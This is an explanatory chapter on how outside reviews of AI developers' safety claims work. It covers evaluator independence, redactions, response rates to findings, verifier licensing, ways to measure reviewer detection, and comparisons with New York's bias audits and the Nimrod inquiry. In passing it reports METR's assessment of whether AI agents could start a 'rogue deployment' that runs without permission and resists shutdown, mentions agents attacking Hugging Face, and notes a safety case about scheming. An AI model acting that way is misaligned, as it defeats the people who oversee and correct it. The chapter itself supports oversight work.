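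The two sides should agree on a pass mark before the test, so that neither can choose one to suit the result. With 300 jobs, they might treat seven or more errors as a failure. An assistant with a true error rate of 1% would fail by bad luck about 3% of the time. One with a true rate of 2% would fail about 39% of the time, and one with a true rate of 3% about 80%. Passing would therefore be poor evidence that the true rate is as low as 1%.

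### Whether buyers use the documents

There is much less evidence about what buyers do with these documents than about what they are supposed to request. The federal memos don't show how many officials read the cards they receive, or whether a card has ever changed a purchase. The GSA clause is too new to have much of a record. Comprehension experiments don't show what buyers do either, because researchers hand people a document and ask them to use it, while a busy buyer may never open it.

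Hospitals could provide better evidence. A US rule required suppliers of certified health-records software to give hospitals information about their predictive tools from January 2025, including how they had tested them. But the most relevant survey, reported in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025), dates from 2023, before the requirement took effect. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked it for bias.

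The survey shows that many customers can test tools themselves, at least when a tool makes one kind of prediction that they can later compare with what happened to the patient. It relied on the hospitals' own accounts and didn't measure how thorough the checks were or whether anyone had read the suppliers' documents first. Hospitals with higher operating margins or in larger health systems were more likely to have done the checks. Hospitals that hadn't done them needed the supplier's documents more, since they had no results of their own to compare them with.

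## Reviewer independence, publication rights and the developer's reply

Most readers of a system card, like a hospital that can't test its own software, have to rely on someone else's review. For the most capable AI models, the developer usually chooses the reviewers, decides what they may see, and has some control over what they may publish. The developer usually doesn't have to reply to the review. At any of these points, a sound objection can fail to reach someone who could act on it.

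### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI select their own outside evaluators, so a company that dislikes a review can pick someone else next time instead of suppressing it. That possibility may put pressure on evaluators even if the company never makes a threat. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs Humane Intelligence, argued in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that evaluators have privileged access but "know that it comes at a cost".

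Financial ties can add to the pressure on reviewers. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* points out that Accenture also has a business arrangement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. The two firms' press releases didn't address the possible conflict of interest. Nothing suggests that it has affected a finding, but a harsh review could strain a relationship that earns Accenture money.

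METR avoids the most direct form of this problem. It is funded by donations and, as it explains in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, takes no payment for its evaluations. But developers give it model access and free computing, and METR has disclosed that this encourages "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It has also disclosed that it works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. METR's policy is to reduce such conflicts where it can and report the rest.

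A reviewer with no industry ties may not know enough to find the faults. Robin Bloomfield, who helped develop the Assurance 2.0 method for safety cases, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Disclosing those ties lets a regulator or customer decide how much weight to give the review, though it doesn't remove any conflict of interest.

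Donations may not be enough to fund evaluators if every large developer needs regular reviews, and the obvious customers for those reviews are the developers themselves. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

### Access to time, records and people

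A developer that doesn't edit a review can still weaken it by giving the reviewer too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. It got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for their work. AEF-1 notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio disclosed the shortfall under that standard, so readers can at least take it into account.

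Reviewers can also receive records late. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, but they ended up spending six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps in the data. If they had left after two days, they would have based their findings on an incomplete record.

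Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because even a million documents can be useless if nobody explains them. But reviewers who work alongside employees may become reluctant to criticise them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calling the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Her warning is plausible, but embedded review of AI companies is too new for anyone to have measured the effect.

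Employees also have to feel safe talking to reviewers. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right, reviewers will learn less from interviews at OpenAI, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

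### The terms METR worked under

METR has published more about its agreements than most reviewers, and the terms changed considerably during 2026.

| METR's work | What the company could do | What METR could do |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February risk report | Veto publication | Publish if Anthropic did not object |
| First Frontier Risk Report, February to March | Withdraw silently before approving the use of its information; redact or anonymise non-public details | Publish the industry report without the companies' approval |
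| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, August to October | Redact any non-public information | State that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, announced in October | Require narrowly defined redactions | Publish without approval and publicly question the redactions |

Anthropic had a veto but let METR publish its judgment that the February report failed to support its own conclusion. That is some evidence of restraint. But nobody can estimate how often companies use a veto from published reviews alone, because vetoed reviews aren't published.

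As with the sabotage report, METR didn't review whether Anthropic should have published more of its evidence. It noted this limit in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust against attempts to shut it down.

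METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could use in the public report. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy, not for approval, and made small changes in response to their comments. METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some reports for review and approval.

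Until a company approved the use of its information, though, it could leave the review without anyone announcing that it had taken part. Suppose a reviewer examines ten companies and finds serious faults at four. If three of those four withdraw, the published report covers seven companies, only one of which has a serious fault. The rate appears to be 14% instead of 40%, even though everything in the report is true. METR's report covers four companies, and readers can't tell from it whether a fifth dropped out.

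METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies affected its judgement. It was fairly slow to object to redactions, and marked them only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and a reviewer should leave out claims it can't defend. But a customer choosing between two of the companies might have wanted the comparisons.

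### The dispute over editorial control

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications. One of these people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

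Both companies objected to this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before had control over their methods, their conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it was seeking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

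Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but they can amount to editorial control because the facts a company considers confidential may be the ones that show how dangerous a model is. If the water company's supplier could classify the length of its test scenarios as a trade secret, a reviewer could call the 2% figure misleading but couldn't explain why.

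More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 15 October Anthropic set out new terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as its evaluators. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, evaluators will have one of three levels of access. Those at the first level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. The third level adds access similar to an employee's.

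Six METR staff are at the third level. They have company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. SecureBio is at the first level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If it concludes that the chapter is wrong, it needs Anthropic's permission to publish that. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

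These terms make it harder for Anthropic to suppress an unfavourable finding by METR. Amodei also wrote that the company could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. But Anthropic itself decides whether a redaction follows that rule. If METR complains about a redaction, readers have to decide whom to believe without seeing the redacted text.

### The redacted assessment of November

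METR published two documents about Anthropic on 5 November, after spending about 11 weeks working with internal data and interviewing employees. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the project had begun well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. The project therefore shows how the earlier terms worked.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the main document, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's staff partly disagreed among themselves and that the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates.

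Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said so at the top of the document and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An outsider can see roughly what is missing but can't check whether the missing evidence supports an estimate of two rather than, say, one and a half. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts who saw it might reach a different figure.

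The second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was about the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had read a private version of the August report, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes how it differed from the public one. Anthropic had publicly put the speedup at less than a factor of two, while its central estimate in the private version was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than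 "less than two".

The public sentence matched the private estimate, so a reader had no obvious reason to question it. But it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was. Even with heavy redactions, METR's right to publish let the public learn something that careful reading would not have revealed.

McCandlish replied on the day of publication in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would have shown other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

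McCandlish gave a specific reason for the redactions and admitted their drawbacks, which is more than critics of evaluation reports usually get. The reason may not fit every deletion, but a regulator with the power to demand the unredacted text, as the European Commission has for models on the EU market, could check the deletions without giving competitors the roadmap.

### How often companies answer

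McCandlish chose to reply, but many findings get no public response. The fullest count comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about the most capable models.

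Most of these findings gave companies nothing to fix. Casper and colleagues kept 211 that were adverse, were based on tests or other observations, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers then searched for public evidence that the companies had responded.

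A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company publicly documented it and explicitly linked it to the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. They also found effects on public policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

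Companies didn't necessarily ignore 86% of the serious problems that outsiders found. A developer might fix a jailbreak without announcing it, partly to avoid advertising the weakness, or announce a new filter without crediting the tester who showed the need for it. It might also have a good reason to do nothing, such as an error by the tester or a plan to retire the model soon. A detailed public rebuttal would answer the objection but wouldn't count as a mitigation.

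The size of this uncertainty is easy to calculate. Let *q* be the share of the 154 findings that companies acted on adequately without saying so in a way that met the definition. The share of significant findings that led to adequate action is then:

(25 + 154*q*) ÷ 179

The share is 14% if *q* is zero, 57% if companies quietly dealt with half of the 154, and 100% if they quietly dealt with all of them. The study can't show which figure is closest to the truth. Its abstract claims only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses.

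To contest a report that a tester broke a model's filters, a customer needs to know whether the weakness is still there. Otherwise she may reject a product that the developer has silently fixed and that is now safe enough, or assume that the published finding led to a fix when the developer did nothing. To find out, she has to ask, and usually no one is required to answer.

The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. At a minimum, a developer could reply to each significant finding by a deadline, stating whether it accepts the finding, what it has changed and who has checked the change. It could send sensitive details to a regulator and publish only the status of each finding. This would also make a later count more informative, because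 a developer could no longer fix a problem properly without reporting it.

### Grading how much a review can assure

Readers also need to know how much a favourable review depends on trusting the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show this.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels they assume less and examine more of the organisation, including its internal use of AI, security and safety decision-making. At the fourth level they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper describes the first level as the best of current practice and recommends it for all developers near the frontier, with the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

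Such a scale would help readers of reviews like METR's in 2025, in which METR took some of Anthropic's answers on trust. Readers who see only the word "agreed" may not realise this, but they could tell from a stated level on the scale. The paper also recommends that each finding list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when one of them changes.

Grades can also mislead, because a level describes how thorough the audit was, not how safe the model is. A company whose level-two audit found serious faults could still advertise that it had undergone a more demanding process than its rivals. Regulators and customers would therefore need to read the level together with the verdict.

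To protect auditors' independence, the paper calls for them to disclose their financial relationships, for a waiting period when people move between auditing and industry, and for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", similar to the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The paper also urges work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

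### Licensed verifiers and the credit-rating objection

Another proposal would make private verification part of the law. Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a version in 2023, and Andrew Freedman's nonprofit Fathom promotes a similar one. According to Scholl's summary in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the government would set standards for safety outcomes and license private organisations to check whether developers meet them. Participation would be voluntary, and certified developers would get partial protection from some kinds of liability. A verifier that failed to uphold the standards could lose its licence.

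Supporters think a system of competing verifiers would let the government decide how much risk is acceptable while specialists work out how to measure it. Competition would give verifiers a reason to develop better tests, and the state wouldn't need to match the developers' expertise. California's difficulty in checking OpenAI's claims about long-range autonomy suggests why a state might want to rely on specialists.

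Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, objects that verifiers would compete to please developers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate packages of loans. If one agency wouldn't give the top rating, the bank could go to another. The agencies had government certification, but a strict agency risked losing business immediately, while the penalties for lax ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Scholl also doubts that customers would insist on strict verifiers of AI, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

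Shopping around can undermine the system even if every verifier is honest. Suppose a model should fail, and each verifier has a 10% chance of passing it by mistake. If the developer can try five verifiers and their mistakes are independent, its chance of getting at least one certificate is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If it gets only one attempt, the chance is 10%. Requiring the developer to disclose every verifier it has approached would help, since a buyer could see that a certificate came after four refusals.

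The usual reply to the objection is to assign verifiers at random, so that a lenient one gains no extra clients. Scholl answers that this would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. The tension is real, but verifiers could compete for something other than the developer's approval. A public body could give more assignments to those that missed the fewest faults, and pay them from a fee it charged all developers. It would then have to measure the verifiers' work, which requires some of the expertise that the government was meant not to need under licensing.

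Another reply is that a verifier could lose its licence. Scholl thinks this threat is weak because governments have been reluctant to destroy large accounting firms when few competitors remain. He notes that FTX's accountants faced a fine of just $745,000 after the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. Hadfield and Clark's version would let a verifier impose meaningful penalties on a developer without dropping it as a client, so being strict would cost the verifier less. Scholl says Fathom's version lacks this feature.

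The comparison with credit ratings holds better for some claims than for others. If a verifier wrongly certifies a filter, other testers may break it within days, exposing the mistake while the certificate is still in use. A wrong judgement about the risk of a rare catastrophe could go unnoticed for many years. Licensing would therefore discipline verifiers more effectively on safeguards than on the risks that most worry its supporters.

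### Bills and the White House accord

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, is similar to the licensed-verifier proposal. It proposed that the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models, and that certified developers receive some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. That protection is a serious drawback for an objector, because a mistaken certificate could weaken her position in court as well as misinform her. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that people be able to report misconduct by them. This might make audits more trustworthy, but enrolment alone wouldn't make any developer undergo one.

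NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no law required outside evaluations of AI models, and that the EU's AI Act only recommended them. California's SB 53 requires large developers only to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Illinois's SB 315 also deals with outside audits, so NPR's statement may not be true everywhere or for long. Even where an audit is required, anyone contesting an evaluation would need to know when the requirement takes effect, who chooses the auditor, and whether anyone outside the company may read the findings.

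The US federal government has so far relied on a promise from AI companies. On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four measures is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and includes no details on how the reviews should work. A company could choose its own reviewer, limit what the reviewer sees and never publish the report, and still keep its promise.

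## Telling a substantive review from a nominal one

A reader who sees only the reviewer's name and verdict can't tell whether a review under the White House accord is substantive or nominal. She can learn more by counting what happened at each of the five steps of contesting a report. No count is reliable on its own, because people who know about it can raise it without improving the review.

| Step | What to count | How someone could inflate it |
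|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the report | Share of claims that come with enough evidence to check | Add easy claims |
| Understanding it | Share of readers' questions that the developer answered | Answer the easy questions, or answer vaguely |
| Checking it | Faults found | List typing errors as faults |
| Objecting | Share of objections that got a reasoned reply | Send a standard paragraph that mentions the objection |
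| Getting an answer | Changes to the report or the decision | Overstate a claim in the draft, then soften it |

Suppose the water company's supplier makes 40 claims in its card and gives enough evidence to check 12 of them, or 30%. If it adds 20 checkable claims about the release date, supported languages and so on, a reader can check 32 of 60, or 53%, but knows no more about safety than before. The engineer can keep such claims from inflating the percentage by first listing the claims her decision depends on and then counting only those.

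She also has to decide what "enough evidence" means. At a minimum, she needs the result and the assumption that connects it to the claim. Of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored, 18 acknowledged some limitations, but only 12 stated any assumptions.

Comprehension scores measure whether readers understood the report, but someone still has to judge whether the developer answered readers' questions. The person who asked could decide whether she got an answer, though a hostile critic might never admit that she had. Replies to objections need a similar judgement. A reply is reasoned if it accepts the objection or gives a reason that, if true, would defeat it. A reply such as "Our experts considered this and remain confident" does neither. Two people could judge the replies separately and publish how often they agreed.

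The number of changes a review produced is an imperfect measure of whether it was substantive. A review that changed something evidently had some power, but a sound report may need no changes, and reviewers who know they will be judged by changes have a reason to demand pointless ones. The count can also be too low if developers fix problems without saying so, as the Belfer Center's may have been. So it helps to record what a reviewer had the power to change as well as what changed.

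### Why few objections prove little

The number of faults a reviewer finds depends on how many there are and how good he is at noticing them. If a report has *F* faults and he notices each with probability *d*, he will find *F* × *d* on average.

A careful reviewer who notices 90% of faults will find an average of 1.8 in a report that has two, and a careless one who notices 10% will find the same number in a report that has 18. Both will probably send the developer one or two objections, even though the second report has far more faults. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to measure *d*, the share of faults a reviewer notices.

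### Planted faults

The most direct way to measure how substantive a review is is to plant errors in a copy of the report. An organiser keeps a list of the errors and gives the copy to the reviewer without revealing where they are. The detection rate is the share of planted errors that the reviewer reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound passages that the reviewer wrongly objects to.

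The organiser might alter ten of the 40 claims in the supplier's card. She could change a percentage so that it no longer matches its counts, offer a ten-minute test as evidence about three-day jobs, or describe a safeguard that customers don't get. If the reviewer objects to seven of the ten altered claims and six of the other 30, his detection rate is 70% and his false-alarm rate appears to be 20%. Both rates matter, because a reviewer who objected to all 40 claims would catch every planted fault but would also object to all 30 unaltered claims.

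The six apparent false alarms also need checking, since some of the unaltered claims may have been wrong already. If three of the six turn out to be genuine faults, the false-alarm rate falls to 3 in 27, or about 11%. The detection rate then gives a rough estimate of how many genuine faults the card contained:

3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 4.3

So he may have missed about one real fault. This assumes that real faults are as easy to notice as planted ones. Planted faults are often neater, in which case the estimate will be too low. Ten planted faults also give only a rough measure of the detection rate, because 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%.

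Medical researchers have run this kind of test on a large scale. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, recruited 607 people who reviewed papers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They sent each person the same three papers, with nine major and five minor errors inserted in each. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. Some reviewers then received training, in person or from a self-study package, but it had only a slight effect. The averages for the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0. Reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper had found more errors than those who didn't.

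These reviewers were doing ordinary peer review of medical papers, so the 29% doesn't apply directly to a team that spends months on a safety case, but it is still a good reason to measure reviewers' detection rates before relying on them. The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming safety case tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* calls this a powerful technique. It probably does help reviewers notice faults, but it could also lead them to raise more false alarms, and only a test with known answers would measure either effect.

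The results of a test with planted faults can mislead too. A developer that organised the test could warn a friendly reviewer, and reviewers who suspect a test may read more carefully than usual. An outside body should therefore choose the faults and keep the list. Reviewers could agree in advance that some of the documents they receive over a year will contain planted faults. The organisers would have to keep the altered copies away from anyone deciding on a real release. They should also avoid using up the few days that reviewers get before a launch, perhaps by running the test on an old report between launches.

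### Estimating missed faults from two reviewers

Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many faults they both missed, and nobody has to plant faults in the report first. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and six are on both lists. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults.

The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If she notices half of all the faults in the report, her 10 are half of the total:

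12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

About four faults therefore remain unseen. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark the fish in one catch, put them back, and count the marked fish in the next catch.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to notice the faults on the first one's list than any others. This is often false because some faults are easier to notice. Imagine a report with 10 obvious faults, which each reviewer notices 90% of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which each notices 10% of the time. Each will find about 11 faults, and about 8.3 will be on both lists. The estimated total is:

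11 × 11 ÷ 8.3 ≈ 14.6

The two reviewers have found about 13.7 different faults and missed about 16, almost all of them subtle, but the estimate is that only one is left. The estimate will also be too low if reviewers have the same training or compare notes before finishing.

If the reviewers look for different things, the estimate will be too high. A statistician and a security specialist may have few findings in common simply because they concentrated on different chapters. If they have none in common, the formula requires dividing by zero and gives no estimate.

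Chance also affects the estimate when the counts are as small as 12, 10 and six. The true total could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to about 25, even if the reviewers are independent. The estimate also depends on which findings are judged to match. If one of the six matching pairs is really two different faults, the overlap falls to five, the estimated total rises from 20 to 24, and the estimated number of unseen faults rises from four to seven. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that few faults remain, though a high one is still a good reason to keep looking.

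The six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case each read it alone at first, as this method requires. Later, two of them each took one branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work. That is a sensible way to find more faults, but it doesn't produce two independent lists of faults in the same text.

### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how a required review can become nominal. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. According to its *AEDT FAQ*, employers in the city can't use an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless they ensure that a bias audit was done and give the required notices.

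An auditor compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and races. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 0.75. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, avoids the term "bias audit" because the audits measure only this kind of bias. An auditor could calculate every ratio correctly without learning whether the tool is unfair to older or disabled applicants, or whether it identifies good employees.

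According to DCWP's guidance, the law doesn't require employers to stop using a tool or take any other specific action in response to an audit's results, even if the ratio is bad, although laws against discrimination still apply. Employers do have to publish a summary of the results, so an applicant or a lawyer could object to them.

In practice, there was often no published audit to contest. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law gives employers a lot of discretion to decide whether it covers their software. The other 373 may have used no such software, decided that the law didn't cover theirs, or broken the law. An outsider can't tell which, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

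State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of DCWP's enforcement in December 2025. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCWP had found one problem among 32 companies. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 cases of possible non-compliance that DCWP had missed. If all 17 were real violations, DCWP detected 1 in 18, or less than 6%. Some may not have been, so the true rate could be higher. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the accuracy of DCWP's reviews and its handling of complaints.

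Complaints could not have made up for the weak reviews. Job applicants often don't know when an AI tool has screened them, according to an audit summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Someone who doesn't know about a tool can't complain about it, so a shortage of complaints is poor evidence that employers are obeying the law. DCWP has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

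### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military surveillance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel touched a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case that was supposed to identify such dangers, and *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why it hadn't.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the inquiry's executive summary. BAE Systems, which had inherited the design, did the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case. The customer, a Ministry of Defence project team, completed the third phase, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

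BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk that the inquiry linked to the loss of XV230, was marked both. At meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately didn't disclose how much remained open. The project team signed off the reports without reading them carefully, and QinetiQ signed them off without reading any of them. The project team later classed H73 as "Tolerable".

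QinetiQ's review could not have found the reports wrong, because the people approving them didn't know what they contained. They could have raised a serious objection without much expertise, by counting the open hazards and asking why BAE Systems was presenting the job as complete. BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

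Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base did not help write it, and very few knew it existed. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to the nuclear industry, he listed other faults of military safety cases. Some gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors tended to check the process rather than the substance. He noted that the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard evidence of audits that "chase paper trails" without establishing what was happening on the ground.

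Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable when used properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and giving the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major role in writing them. In his *Nimrod Review* statement, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations.

### What carries over to AI

In both cases the rules required reviews, but that didn't make the reviews substantive. A law requiring AI developers to hire outside reviewers could fail in the same way if it let developers decide what the review covers, or let reviewers approve documents without showing what they had read.

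The Comptroller's method should work for AI. A state auditor could take ten system cards that an agency had accepted, have other people review them, and count the faults that the agency missed. A reader can also count the hazards or doubts that a safety case lists but leaves unresolved, which was the most obvious fault in the Nimrod safety case. DeepMind left ten open in its scheming safety case, though it disclosed them publicly. Haddon-Cave's advice about operators also applies to customers. The water company's planners know about the old pipes and the night staff, which the developer's card doesn't cover.

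Other parts of the two cases don't apply to AI safety reviews. Anyone with the data can recalculate a bias ratio, but there is no agreed formula for the risk that a model will evade human control. The Comptroller could also compare the department's work with a written law, whereas the second reviewer of an AI safety argument may simply disagree with the first. The Nimrod inquiry could look for a known hazard because an aircraft had burned, while reviewers of AI models have to judge hazards that haven't yet caused a catastrophe. The inquiry also examined only one safety case, chosen because of the crash, so it can't show how often equally poor reviews are followed by no accident.

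The timescales also differ. The Nimrod safety case took about four years to complete, and the aircraft had been flying for more than 30 years. A review that took four years would be useless for a model that its developer replaces within months.

### A scoring sheet

The sheet below is original to this reference and untested. It applies the five measures to the outside review of DeepMind's safety case, scoring each question 0 for no, 1 for partly and 2 for yes. The last question is about what the review could have changed, not what it did change.

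| Question | Evidence | Score | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the reviewers check the claims that mattered? | They had DeepMind's paper and tests, but no definition of severe harm or clear description of the deployed system | 1 | How much the missing material matters |
| Did the developer answer their questions? | DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand, but there was little contact after that | 1 | Whether to count questions that the reviewers had no opportunity to ask |
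| Could the review find serious faults? | It listed 20 doubts, half of them new, but had no planted faults or estimate of what it missed | 1 | Whether the faults it found are enough for a 2 |
| Did the main objections get a reasoned reply? | The reviewers record none | 0 | Whether DeepMind replied elsewhere |
| Could the review have changed the report or the decision? | It came too late for the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but DeepMind could still revise its argument or improve the next one | 1 | Whether a voluntary change after the release should count |

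The scores add up to 4 out of 10. A scorer who put more weight on the faults the reviewers found would give a 5, and one who counted only the release decision would give a 3.

The total also doesn't show the most important difference between reviews, which is whether they are substantive or nominal. A review in which the reviewers had full access and got complete answers to every question would also score 4, even if they lacked the ability to find faults, got no replies to their objections and had no power to change anything. That review would be nominal, because a 0 on either the third or the last question makes any review nominal.

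The DeepMind review was a nominal check on the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro but a substantive check on the argument, though DeepMind had no obligation to act on it. DeepMind could raise the fourth score to 2 by replying in detail about the undefined harm and the CrowdStrike counterexample, without any more work by the reviewers.
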